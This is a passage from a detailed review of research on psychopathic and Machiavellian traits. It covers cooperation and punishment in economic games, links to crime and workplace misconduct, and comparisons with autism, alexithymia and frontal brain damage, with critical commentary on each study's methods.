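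Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008) found clearer differences in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, which compared psychopathic offenders in high-security psychiatric hospitals with men from the general population. The offenders defected more, and they earned more because their opponent was forgiving. It was a computer that played "tit for two tats", retaliating only after two defections in a row. With the shop profits above, someone who alternated between defecting and cooperating would never face retaliation, and would average 35% a round instead of 30%. The two groups also differed in more than psychopathy, since only the offenders were locked up.

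Testori, Harris and colleagues used the same forgiving strategy with 192 players and found much weaker links. Cooperation correlated −.15 with total psychopathy scores and −.17 with fearless dominance. The correlation with coldheartedness (−.14) just missed significance. Some players saw a smiling face after they cooperated or a sad one after they defected, but the faces didn't significantly change how much people cooperated. The study therefore couldn't show whether psychopathic people are less moved by a sad face than others are.

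Curry, Chesters and Viding found in *The psychopath's dilemma* (2011) that students who scored higher on the PPI's Machiavellian egocentricity subscale cooperated less in one-off games. Lee (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathic Traits and Affective Feedback on Cooperation*, found the same for this subscale in a repeated game with 237 people. These results are unsurprising, since the subscale measures willingness to exploit others.

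If psychopathic people cooperate mainly when it pays, the link between psychopathy and defection should be strongest when they don't expect to meet the other player again. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* reports that offenders with more psychopathic traits cooperated less in one-off games. It also mentions a study in which students with high psychopathy scores tended to defect when nothing suggested a future meeting. But the pattern is not consistent, because psychopathic traits were not linked to cooperation in the offender study's comparison group of people outside prison.

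### Retaliation between students

In most of these studies, a computer chose the opponent's moves. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) had real people play each other. The researchers gave the LSRP to 448 male students, selected 60 who scored in the top or bottom quarter, and paired them for 40 rounds.

High scorers were not significantly more likely to defect. In the first round, or when their opponent had just cooperated, they defected 42% of the time, compared with 45% for low scorers. After an opponent had defected, they defected 78% of the time, compared with 68% for low scorers, but the test of this difference overstates the evidence because it treats each choice as if it came from a different student. The difference fits Hilbig and Thielmann's finding that people high in the D factor take revenge more often when it is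 free.

Balbuena and colleagues suggest that the threat of such retaliation may make other people cooperate. Despite retaliating, however, high scorers did not win more points on average than low scorers (73 versus 74). High scorers did better against low scorers than against each other.

### How many high scorers a group can absorb

If callous people do well mainly at the expense of cooperative ones, their effect on a group should depend on how many of them it contains. Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth tested this with 190 students, arranged in rings of 5 to 11 so that each player had two neighbours. In each of 50 rounds, a player could give up 20 points so that both neighbours received 60 points each, or do nothing. If everyone gave, each player gained 100 points a round, and if nobody gave, nobody gained anything. This resembles a public goods game, in which people decide how much to contribute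 to a fund that benefits the whole group.

"High scorers" were students in the top quarter of the sample on a short version of the PPI-R. The last column of the table comes from the researchers' simplest statistical model.

| Share of high scorers | Groups | Players | Chance that a typical player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 62 | 70% |
| About 20% | 6 | 55 | 62% |
| About 50% | 8 | 73 | 49% |

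Only the groups with about 50% high scorers cooperated significantly less than the groups with none. In the full model, a player's own psychopathy score did not significantly predict cooperation. Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth conclude that being in a group with many high scorers makes people cooperate less, whatever their own scores.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its 190 players might suggest, because it in effect compared eight groups with nine. Players in a ring react to each other, so a chance defection early on can spread through the group. The model accounts for repeated choices by the same player but not for this influence between players, so the result is less certain than its p-value implies. The researchers also don't report how the low scorers in mixed groups behaved, so the high scorers may have defected more themselves.

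The difference between "high" and "low" was also small. Total scores ranged only from 85 to 111, and the average was well below that of the general population. Such a small difference in personality seems unlikely to change a group this much.

### Who repays trust

The trust game measures trust and trustworthiness separately. In *Take the Money and Run*, Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2016) paired 220 Spanish students at random and paid them according to their choices. The first player could take €10 for each player or trust the second player to choose between two outcomes.

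| Choices | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player doesn't trust | €10 | €10 |
| First player trusts, second repays the trust | €20 | €20 |
| First player trusts, second takes the money | €5 | €30 |

Repaying the trust cost the second player €10. The pairs were anonymous and played only once, so the first player could not retaliate and the second had no reputation to protect.

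Of the 110 first players, 52 trusted their partner. Of those partners, 33 repaid the trust and 19 took the money. Those who trusted earned €14.52 on average, more than the €10 they were guaranteed if they didn't trust. Psychopathy scores were not significantly related to trusting, but students who took the money scored higher on both halves of the LSRP than those who repaid. The odds of repaying also fell by about 65% for each standard deviation increase in a broader measure that combined selfish, manipulative traits with low agreeableness.

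A lack of concern for the first player could explain this, but so could rashness. The students who took the money were also more impulsive and keener on thrills, and with only 52 of them it is hard to separate these traits. Second players' odds of repaying nearly doubled for each standard deviation increase in their score on a reasoning test, although taking the money was obviously more profitable. This is evidence against the idea that intelligent people are generally more exploitative, but Ibáñez and colleagues did not test whether better reasoning also predicts repayment among callous students.

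In 2002, the economists Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith used a Machiavellianism questionnaire to try to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game. Niemi and Young (2013), in *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, describe Machiavellian people as exploiting others' trust, even though they are often popular and good at building alliances. These traits are compatible if Machiavellians repay trust when they need an ally and otherwise take the money.

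### Giving under the threat of punishment

Researchers need to observe the same people with and without a threat to find out whether they behave well only when they have to. Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) did this using a brain scanner in *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*. According to Swissinfo, participants decided how much of a sum to share with another person. In one condition, the recipient could do nothing about an unfair division, as in the dictator game. In the other, the recipient could punish the giver financially.

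Niemi and Young summarise the results as showing that the most Machiavellian participants gave least when they could not be punished, increased their giving most when they could, and earned more than the others. Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment* reports that the most ruthless participants gave little or nothing when they were safe but, when retaliation was possible, gave enough to avoid it. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, told the magazine that such people "have a fine sense of when punishment is in the air".

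An invented example shows why this is advantageous. Suppose three people each divide 100 units twice. The first time, they cannot be punished. The second time, the recipient takes away 70 units from anyone who gives less than 40. The names for the three types come from *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*.

| Type | Gives when safe | Gives under threat | Keeps in total |
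|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary complier | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Sanction-based complier | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Non-complier | 0 | 0 | 130 |

Voluntary compliers act fairly regardless of incentives, while sanction-based compliers do so only to avoid punishment. The two behave the same under threat of punishment, but without it, sanction-based compliers behave like non-compliers. A researcher who tested only one condition would therefore confuse two of the three types.

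Spitzer's more Machiavellian participants resemble the sanction-based complier. They gave little when safe from punishment and much more under threat. These two findings are not independent evidence, because if everyone gives about the same under threat, those who gave least when safe must increase their giving most. But the increase does show that they noticed the threat and responded to it, which a non-complier would not do.

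People who gave more under threat may have had reasons besides the fear of losing money. Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules* points out that the power to punish raises the recipient's status, which may change what counts as a fair division. *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment* adds that people who want to follow a norm may treat punishment as a sign of disapproval and try to avoid the guilt. These explanations could apply to anyone who gave more under threat, but they are less convincing for people who gave almost nothing when they couldn't be punished.

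In Spitzer and colleagues' scans, people who increased their giving more had more activity in two frontal regions, and activity in one of them, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, was strongly related to Machiavellianism. *A Neural Mechanism of Strategic Social Choice under Sanction-Induced Norm Compliance* (Makwana, Grön and colleagues, 2015) found that when retaliation was possible, a region involved in understanding other people's thoughts had stronger connections with regions involved in valuing outcomes. This suggests that people think about the recipient's likely reaction. Strategic giving may thus use cognitive empathy, but it need not require much, since it is easy to predict that a recipient will resent getting nothing.

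### Whether psychopathic people ignore the threat

Niemi and Young contrast these results with the claim that psychopathic people disregard signs of punishment. The claim comes partly from experiments outside economic games. Rilling and colleagues cite several in which psychopathic people were slow to learn to associate a signal with something unpleasant. Someone who learns this slowly might keep defecting after others start to retaliate, and so end up a non-complier.

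The evidence from games is mixed on whether psychopathic people disregard punishment. Balbuena and colleagues describe a study in which fearless dominance was an advantage against forgiving opponents but a disadvantage against harsh ones. They take this to mean that psychopathic people adjust their selfishness to the opponent. But people who adjusted well should not do worse than others against a harsh opponent, so the result seems to support the claim that they disregard punishment. On the other hand, the students who tended to defect when they didn't expect to meet the other player again were apparently sensitive to future consequences.

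Machiavellianism and psychopathy can't be opposites in how people respond to the threat of punishment, because many people score high on both. If Machiavellians respond more than others to a threat and psychopathic people respond less, the difference must come from traits the two groups don't share, such as impulsivity or fearlessness. Researchers could test this by measuring both traits in the same people and having them divide money with and without the threat of punishment.

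Spitzer's results also do not show that Machiavellians are selfish because they lack empathy. A cynic who believes everyone else would keep the money may feel entitled to keep it too.

### Small sums and unseen partners

Anonymity helps researchers separate fairness from concern for reputation. If a student gives up €10 for a stranger who will never know who she is, she can't be hoping for a favour in return. But the researchers can usually see what she does, and some people may act fairly to impress them. These games can therefore overestimate how fair people are when nobody is watching.

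The sums are also small. Balbuena and colleagues paid one cent a point, so two players who cooperated in all 40 rounds would have earned a dollar each, and two who always defected, 40 cents. A callous student may not think it worth cheating someone for 60 cents, and his restraint is weak evidence of what he would do for $60,000.

Computer opponents cause a further problem when participants are meant to believe they are playing a person. In Testori, Harris and colleagues' study, players who thought their opponent was human were more likely to keep cooperating than those who knew it was a computer. Cynical people may be quicker to suspect a trick, and if they guess correctly, they know defecting hurts nobody. Some of the link between dark traits and selfish play could therefore reflect suspicion rather than callousness.

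Finally, players in these games know from the rules whether anyone can punish them. An embezzler has to estimate the chance that someone will check the accounts, and he may be wrong. Spitzer's Machiavellian participants responded well to a threat the researchers had explained to them, which is easier than judging the risk of getting caught.

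## Offending and conduct at work

Records of crime and misconduct at work help to show whether psychopathic people, whose answers to moral questions are mostly close to normal, also behave normally. These records are useful because someone thinking of robbing a shop or stealing from an employer has to guess what they could lose, and usually has more at stake, whereas players in a money game know exactly what they could lose.

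### How strongly psychopathy is linked to harm

In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo collected 33 reviews containing 78 meta-analyses. The outcomes included reoffending, misconduct in prisons and hospitals, bullying, violence against partners and aggression in laboratory tasks. Because many of the meta-analyses overlapped, the three researchers pooled only 17 results, covering about 77,000 people. The correlation between psychopathy and these outcomes was .28 (95% confidence interval .23 to .34). If scores follow bell curves, about 59 of every 100 people in the upper half on psychopathy would also be in the upper half on dangerousness, compared with 50 if there were no link.

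The correlation was higher when people rated their own psychopathy (.34) than when clinicians rated it (.21). In many of the self-report studies, people also described their own aggression, which may inflate the correlation. The outcomes also differed, since two of the six clinician-rated results concern sexual reoffending, which psychopathy predicts poorly (.07 among young offenders and .14 in a mostly adult literature). The other four, on general and violent outcomes, average .27.

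### What the emotional traits add

Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare the two factors of the PCL-R, but too few reviews reported them separately. The table gives the results they list from an older meta-analysis by Walters. The last column is a rough calculation of what Factor 1 (interpersonal and emotional traits) would add to Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial lifestyle), assuming the factors correlate at .5.

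| Outcome | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, controlling for Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | .15 | .32 | −.01 |
| Violent reoffending | .18 | .26 | .07 |
| Sexual reoffending | .05 | .08 | .01 |
| Violence in an institution | .12 | .22 | .01 |

Factor 2 has an obvious advantage because it counts past offences. If two equally callous men leave prison on the same day, and one was first arrested at 13 and has twice broken the terms of his release, that man scores higher on the antisocial facet. He is also more likely to be arrested again, because whatever got him into trouble before, such as drug debts or violent friends, is probably still there. His score would predict his next arrest even if his personality had nothing to do with it. Gillespie and colleagues cite correlations of .20 to .30 for criminal history and juvenile delinquency alone, about the same as for the whole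 checklist.

*Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact* (Camp, Skeem and colleagues, 2010) pooled 32 results from 10,555 people. An impulsive and antisocial history predicted violence about equally well whether or not the person was also cold and manipulative.

But controlling for Factor 2 may also remove some of the effect of callousness. If a callous boy starts stealing from classmates at 12 because he doesn't mind upsetting them, his record is partly an effect of his callousness. Gillespie and colleagues describe evidence that psychopathic traits and antisocial behaviour each affect the other. Children with psychopathic tendencies go on to do more severe harm than other children whose early behaviour was equally bad, but another long-term study suggests that antisocial behaviour changes the traits more than the traits change behaviour. Factor 1 also covers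 charm and lying, not just coldness, so the last column is only a rough guide to what a lack of feeling contributes.

Callousness looks more important in studies that use questionnaires. In a meta-analysis of the triarchic model covering 9,334 people, aggression correlated .48 with meanness, .45 with disinhibition and only .12 with boldness. But the questions about meanness and aggression overlap, since admitting to exploiting people is close to admitting to aggression. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* recommends following people over time and asking others about them, because most research on the dark triad relies on self-reports collected on one occasion.

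### Theft, bullying and job performance

Most people with dark traits are not in prison, and their misconduct is more likely to appear at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) covers 245 samples with 43,907 people. Of these samples, 146 included job performance or "counterproductive" behaviour, such as theft, sabotage, bullying and unexcused absence. The table gives the correlations, adjusted upward for imprecise measurement.

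| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.10 | .07 |
| Machiavellianism | −.07 | .25 |
| Narcissism | −.03 (not significant) | .43 |

Psychopathy's correlation of .07 with misconduct is surprisingly low compared with Gillespie and colleagues' .28. Range restriction may explain a small part of the difference. Of the 146 samples, 60 came from law enforcement, and many of these were assessed with a "psychopathic deviate" scale from a general clinical questionnaire, which employers sometimes use to screen applicants. If police forces reject the highest scorers, the correlation will be weaker. The standard deviation on this scale was about 77% of that in the general norms, but correcting for this would raise the correlation only from .07 to about .09. The scale itself, or the kind of misconduct that employers record, probably matters more.

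Psychopathy was also less closely linked to misconduct in jobs with authority, including police and prison officers as well as managers. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people who reach such positions may have better self-control. Alternatively, they may misbehave in ways that the usual measures miss. For example, a police officer might never steal from his employer but provoke suspects so that he has an excuse to hit them.

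When O'Boyle and colleagues analysed psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism together, higher psychopathy predicted less misconduct (a coefficient of −.39). This is probably a statistical artefact. Psychopathy overlaps so much with the other two traits that, given their links to misconduct, we would expect psychopathy and misconduct to correlate at about .46. The actual correlation was .07, and the negative coefficient accounts for the difference. But the psychopathy figures came disproportionately from police officers and others with authority, so the calculation combines results from different kinds of people.

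Machiavellian employees misbehaved somewhat more than others and performed slightly worse. This doesn't fit well with the theory that Machiavellians are patient schemers, who should protect their reputations by impressing their bosses and avoiding misconduct that could get them fired. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that highly intelligent Machiavellians might perform very well, but they had no data to test this.

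### Does intelligence keep callous people out of trouble?

Psychologists use the term "successful psychopathy" for people who have many of the core traits of psychopathy but succeed, or at least avoid crime. One hypothesis is that intelligence makes this possible. A clever, callous man may see that fraud is likely to end in prison, or have a well-paid job that makes fraud unnecessary.

In *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013) studied 372 American undergraduates. They found some evidence that psychopathy was less closely linked to crime among the more intelligent students, particularly those with high verbal intelligence.

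Studies of young offenders have found the opposite. Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* summarises a study by Ashley Hampton and colleagues (2014) of 1,354 serious offenders aged 14 to 18 in Philadelphia and Phoenix. At the start, those with both higher psychopathy scores and higher IQs reported the most offending, both aggressive and for money. Three years later, this held only for offending for money, and seven years later only for aggression. In *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, Muñoz, Frick and colleagues (2008) likewise found that youths with both callous traits and good verbal ability reported the most violence. They also sweated least when an opponent provoked them in a computer game, so a hot temper probably doesn't explain their violence.

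Results from adult offenders are mixed. Johansson and Kerr (2005) found the most severe criminal histories among the most intelligent psychopathic prisoners, while intelligent prisoners without psychopathy had the fewest problems. But among 270 young Swedish men convicted of violence, intelligence did not significantly change the link between psychopathy and aggression.

The samples may explain part of the conflict. A study of arrested teenagers leaves out any clever, callous teenagers who have avoided arrest, the very group the hypothesis is about. Students have mostly stayed out of serious trouble, and their crimes are likely to be minor. Wall and colleagues also used the PPI-R, which gives points for social confidence, while Hampton and colleagues used a youth version of Hare's checklist.

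Chance is another likely explanation. Wall and colleagues note that such interactions typically explain only 0.1% to 0.3% of the variance. An ordinary regression would need roughly 2,600 to 7,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one, and their method needs even more. None of these studies was that large, so the significant results probably exaggerate any real effect and could even be in the wrong direction.

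### Does self-control?

The other hypothesis is that some callous people learn to restrain themselves. In Hampton and colleagues' cohort, teenagers with higher psychopathy scores at the start gained more impulse control over the next seven years, especially those classed as successful. But they may simply have had more room to improve. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* reports that psychopathy was linked to denser tissue in a frontal region involved in self-control. The study describes its findings as correlational and preliminary, and denser tissue doesn't show that people used it to resist temptation.

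The definitions also pose a problem, because both psychopathy and low self-control include impulsivity and thrill-seeking, as *Overlapping measures or constructs?* explains. Someone with excellent self-control therefore can't have the full set of psychopathic traits. The hypothesis makes more sense for people who score high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2, and Walters's figures suggest that such people reoffend little more than others. Those figures are probably better evidence that callous people can stay within the law than any of the studies of intelligence.

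Some callous teenagers behave fairly well. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes a group whose callous and unemotional traits stayed high over time but who had few symptoms of conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. They were less anxious, and less aggressive when provoked, than teenagers with both the traits and the symptoms. The study suggests that better control of their emotions and behaviour protected them. However, low aggression is close to what defined the group, and low anxiety could mean that they had less emotion to control. In a study of adults by Kessler and colleagues, cited by O'Boyle and colleagues, Machiavellians who wanted to keep their power in an organisation were more conscientious and less prone to most kinds of misconduct.

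These people show that someone can behave acceptably without much feeling for others, but it isn't clear whether they do so out of principle or fear of punishment.

### When people do what they think is wrong

Ordinary people also do things they consider wrong. In Wall and colleagues' study, 42% of the students admitted to at least one crime other than drunk driving, and presumably few of them think crime is generally acceptable. So a psychopathic man who condemns theft and then steals is not different in kind from other people for that reason alone. To show that his gap between judgement and conduct is unusually wide, researchers would have to compare him with people who make the same judgements but have fewer psychopathic traits. The large reviews of offending and work behaviour did not measure moral judgement, so they can't be used for this comparison.

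A rough calculation still suggests that unusual judgements explain little of the offending. Psychopathy correlates at .16 with willingness to make sacrifices in moral dilemmas. If this willingness correlated at .5 with harmful conduct, which is a generous assumption, and psychopathy affected conduct only through such judgements, then psychopathy would correlate with harmful conduct at .16 × .5 = .08, far below the observed .28. Imprecise tests of judgement could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

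Psychopathic people may know right from wrong and still offend because they lack control, rather than because they don't care. One man may hit his brother during an argument and be ashamed by the evening. Another may hit his brother until he hands over their mother's bank card, and feel nothing. Both know they did wrong and could have the same criminal record, but only the second man doesn't care. Impulsive and antisocial traits predict reoffending better than cold ones, so poor control may explain more of the gap between psychopathic people's moral knowledge and their conduct than indifference does.

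Indifference may matter more for planned harm. A meta-analysis in Gillespie and colleagues' review found that psychopathy as a whole correlated equally with violence used to get something and violence in response to provocation (.33 for both). But scores on a questionnaire about callous and unemotional traits alone correlated more strongly with planned aggression (.41) than with reactive aggression (.30). We would expect this if sympathy for a victim normally stops people from hurting someone for gain, although here too people were describing themselves.

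## Autism, alexithymia and frontal brain damage

Psychopathic people differ from others in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences affect their moral judgement or conduct. A man with a high PCL-R score may be callous, impulsive and dishonest, and may also have left school early. Researchers can narrow down the causes by studying people who share only some of these traits.

Suppose one group has trouble feeling for others but understands their thoughts well, and another group has the opposite problem. If the first group makes mistakes only about victims' suffering and the second only about people's intentions, low intelligence or lack of effort can't explain both results, because either would make both groups worse at both tasks. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Normal results are harder to interpret, because people may reach the usual verdict in an unusual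 way.

### Autism and the two kinds of empathy

Autism is a developmental condition that involves difficulty with social communication, along with restricted or repetitive behaviour. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* notes that the psychiatrist Christopher Gillberg proposed "disorders of empathy" as a name for all forms of autism. The idea that autistic people simply lack empathy is now out of date. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies and found that autistic people mostly had trouble with cognitive empathy, not affective empathy.

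One of the 36 studies, *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010), compared 21 autistic boys, 21 boys with psychopathic traits, 23 with other conduct problems and 31 without any of these difficulties. The autistic boys were worse at taking other people's perspective but showed no deficit in affective empathy. The boys with psychopathic traits could take others' perspective but cared less about victims' feelings. The paper also describes earlier evidence that autistic people show as much concern as others once the other person's point of view is clear to them. An autistic man on the train might not work out why the woman is crying, but he might feel as sorry as anyone when he learns that her father has died.

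The evidence for both halves of this contrast is mixed. Maguire and colleagues describe cognitive empathy as intact in psychopathic adults, but most of the adult studies behind this compared students with high and low scores on trait questionnaires. Song and colleagues, who pooled many more studies, found a slight deficit. In autism, some studies find weaker emotional responses. For example, people with many autistic traits are less likely to yawn when others do. This seems to be partly because they spend less time looking at people's eyes, so the result may reflect attention more than feeling.

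The two groups also behave differently. Maguire and colleagues cite a review that found little evidence that autistic people are more likely to commit crimes, although estimates of the proportion who do ranged from 0.2% to 62.8%. They also report that autistic people feel bad when they believe they have hurt someone. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett has used this combination of poor cognitive empathy and evident conscience in an argument about moral agency.

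### Deliberate harm and accidents

Autistic children and adults can usually tell moral rules from conventional ones, according to several studies cited by Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*. This seems to show that the distinction doesn't require good cognitive empathy. But Margoni and Surian (2016) point out in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* that autistic people may pass the test by attending to consequences. When a child in one of the test's stories hits another, he both intends and causes harm, so someone who ignored his intention would still give the right answer.

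Patil and colleagues also report that autistic people tend to justify the distinction by referring to rules, whereas others usually mention the victim's suffering. Blair's psychopathic patients also mentioned victims less often. If autistic people, whose affective empathy is mostly normal, do the same, failing to mention a victim is weak evidence of not caring about him.

Accidents are a better test of whether people consider intentions in their moral judgments, because the intention is innocent and the outcome is bad. Psychopathic prisoners were more lenient than other prisoners about accidents such as Grace's poisoned coffee. Autistic people tend to judge accidents more harshly than others do, though not every study finds this. Patil and colleagues suggest that autistic people are upset by the victim's suffering but have trouble giving enough weight to the innocent belief of the person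 who caused it.

These results look like a double dissociation, in which weak affective empathy goes with lenient judgments of accidents and weak cognitive empathy with harsh ones. The evidence for the autism half is stronger, because the result for psychopathic prisoners was only borderline significant. Studies of students offer some further support. Maguire and colleagues reported that students with many autistic traits blamed story characters more for their mistakes. In another study, students high in psychopathic traits judged misdemeanours less harshly than low scorers did, while autistic traits made no difference.

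### Autistic people with callous traits

Some people have both autistic and psychopathic traits, but it is unclear how many. In one study that Maguire and colleagues reviewed, 22% of autistic adolescents scored above a threshold for callous and unemotional traits that only 6% of the general population should exceed. A second study, using a different scale, classified 51% as high in such traits. In a third, autistic boys had average scores.

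These figures may reflect the questionnaires more than autism, because nobody has validated the scales for autistic children. If a boy feels a lot but expresses it in ways his mother doesn't recognise, she will rate him as showing his feelings less openly than he does, and his score for being unemotional will be too high. In the sample that produced the 22% figure, the average IQ was only 72.5, and participants with more callous traits tended to have lower IQs.

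Rogers and colleagues proposed in 2006 that callousness in autistic people is a "double hit", an additional problem with a separate cause. They found that autistic boys with callous traits had more trouble than other autistic boys recognising sadness and distinguishing moral from conventional rules. The trouble with moral rules was therefore linked to callousness rather than to autism itself, as Blair's theory would predict.

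Other studies of this combination disagree. Among five-year-olds with conduct problems, those with both autistic and callous traits had the weakest affective empathy. But among ten-year-old boys with conduct problems, autistic traits seemed to reduce the effect of callousness on affective empathy. Maguire and colleagues suggest that differences in sex, age and the empathy measure may explain the disagreement.

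### Separating alexithymia from autism

Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, is common in autism. Patil and colleagues give rates of 40–65% among autistic people, compared with about 10% in the general population. According to the "alexithymia hypothesis", autism itself impairs only the understanding of other minds, and alexithymia causes any trouble autistic people have sharing other people's feelings.

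Researchers can test this by measuring both traits and comparing autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which, after this was done, autism was no longer linked to unusual brain responses to other people's pain or to lower self-reported empathy. Researchers who study autism without measuring alexithymia may therefore attribute to autism a lack of empathy that only some of their autistic participants have.

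Alexithymia may also affect answers to moral dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia to a greater willingness to sacrifice someone to save others, through weaker concern for the victim. Patil and colleagues think concern for the people who would otherwise die has less influence than concern for the victim, because people focus on the single, identifiable person they would have to harm.

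Patil and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 15 autistic adults, seven of whom had clinical levels of alexithymia, and 16 non-autistic adults, none of whom had clinical levels. In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to his death to save others, the autistic group agreed to the sacrifice about 12 percentage points less often, but the difference was not significant. A comparison this small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger.

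Patil and colleagues found two opposing influences within the autistic group. People with more alexithymia had less concern for the victim and were more willing to sacrifice him. Those with more autistic traits felt more personal distress in difficult social situations and were less willing to sacrifice him. The two effects could cancel out, so the group's average would look normal even though its members reached their answers in unusual ways.

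This explanation is plausible, but 15 people are far too few to establish it. After controlling for age, gender and depression, the standardised coefficients were .84 for alexithymia and −.70 for autistic traits. Coefficients this large can arise because the two traits overlap. If, as a made-up example, the traits correlated at .6 and no other variable had an effect, alexithymia alone would correlate with willingness to sacrifice at .42 and autistic traits at −.20. Neither correlation would be significant among 15 people. Patil and colleagues mention a study in which alexithymia predicted the moral judgements of non-autistic people but not those of autistic people.

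The autistic participants reported more emotional arousal than the others in response to every kind of scenario, including practical problems with no moral content, so their distress may not be specifically about harming someone either.

### Frontal damage in adults

People with damage to the vmPFC, the frontal region that helps people weigh outcomes, provide better evidence of a cause than correlations between traits do, because an injury or tumour can change a previously normal adult. The most famous patient is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived such an injury in the nineteenth century. Deming and colleagues note that the story of his change from a dependable man into a disrespectful and irresponsible one rests partly on anecdote.

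The evidence from modern patients is clearer. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* reports that people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is injured in adulthood typically perform normally on tests of intelligence and language. But they become self-centred, lack empathy, make poor decisions and have blunted emotions, apart from outbursts that often follow frustration. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott, 2013) cites a study by Koenigs and Tranel in which carers observed less guilt in such patients.

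Patients with frontal brain damage still know moral rules and can explain them in a laboratory. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that these patients reject self-serving violations, such as cheating for personal gain, as often as other people do. Their judgements differ more from other people's on dilemmas that pit an upsetting act against a greater benefit. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, showed this in six patients with damage on both sides of the brain, and other groups have found the same.

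A weak emotional response is a likely reason. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study by Moretto and colleagues that measured sweating while people considered such dilemmas. Healthy people who sweated more were less willing to harm someone for the greater good. The patients did not sweat more before accepting the harm.

Brain damage in general doesn't have this effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested people with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. These patients accepted fewer sacrifices than healthy people and showed more emotional arousal, the opposite of the vmPFC pattern.

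Adult patients with vmPFC damage may also reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Deming and colleagues report that theorists cite the Wisconsin prison study of money games as evidence that psychopathic people behave like these patients. The low-anxiety psychopathic men in that study rejected more unfair offers, so the comparison implies that the patients do too. If so, the patients have not lost all emotion, since rejecting an offer probably requires some anger. More frequent rejection would also fit their outbursts when frustrated.

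Despite these similarities, Deming and colleagues point out that patients with vmPFC damage rarely show the full set of psychopathic traits. Their bad decisions tend to hurt the patients themselves more than other people.

### Damage in early childhood

Frontal damage seems to affect morality more severely when it happens early in life. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two young adults, studied by Anderson and colleagues in 1999, who had suffered frontal damage as small children, lacked empathy and behaved amorally. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old.

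Both patients grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and both had normal scores on intelligence tests. Yet they lied, stole, threatened or hit people, neglected their own children and showed no remorse. When Anderson and colleagues tested their moral reasoning with Kohlberg's dilemmas, the patients thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. The same researchers had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally did not steal or attack others and could still reason about social problems in the laboratory.

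An obvious explanation is that the adults had learned moral rules before their injuries. A man who goes deaf at 50 can still speak, while a child born deaf has much more trouble learning to. Similarly, people may need normal emotional responses to learn moral rules but not to remember them. Following them seems to require emotion at any age, since the adult patients also behaved badly in ordinary life.

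The severity of the early cases is surprising because young brains often recover well from damage. Children who lose the language areas of the left hemisphere, for example, usually learn to speak reasonably well. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning.

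Taber-Thomas and colleagues found further evidence that the timing of the injury matters. People injured during development gave more self-interested moral judgements, as did psychopathic participants, but people injured as adults did not.

But this evidence comes from very few people, and their injuries differed. The woman had damage on both sides of the brain, while the man had damage only on the right. Patients are also more likely to reach a researcher if they have got into trouble. Two others with early frontal damage, whose moral development had also stopped at an immature stage, came to psychiatrists' attention because of their behaviour. In a series of seven people with early frontal damage, five had serious social problems despite normal intelligence, one had wider cognitive problems as well, and one had no significant impairment. Researchers have seldom directly tested moral reasoning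 in people with early damage to a specific brain region, according to *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions*.

Anderson's two cases support the idea that emotion helps people acquire moral competence, but they don't show that the emotion has to be empathy. In a gambling game, both patients kept choosing cards that lost money in the long run. They didn't sweat before a risky choice, though they sweated normally at a loud noise. The girl had hardly responded to punishment since she was three, so she may have failed to learn moral rules because she wasn't afraid of punishment, rather than because other children's tears didn't upset her.

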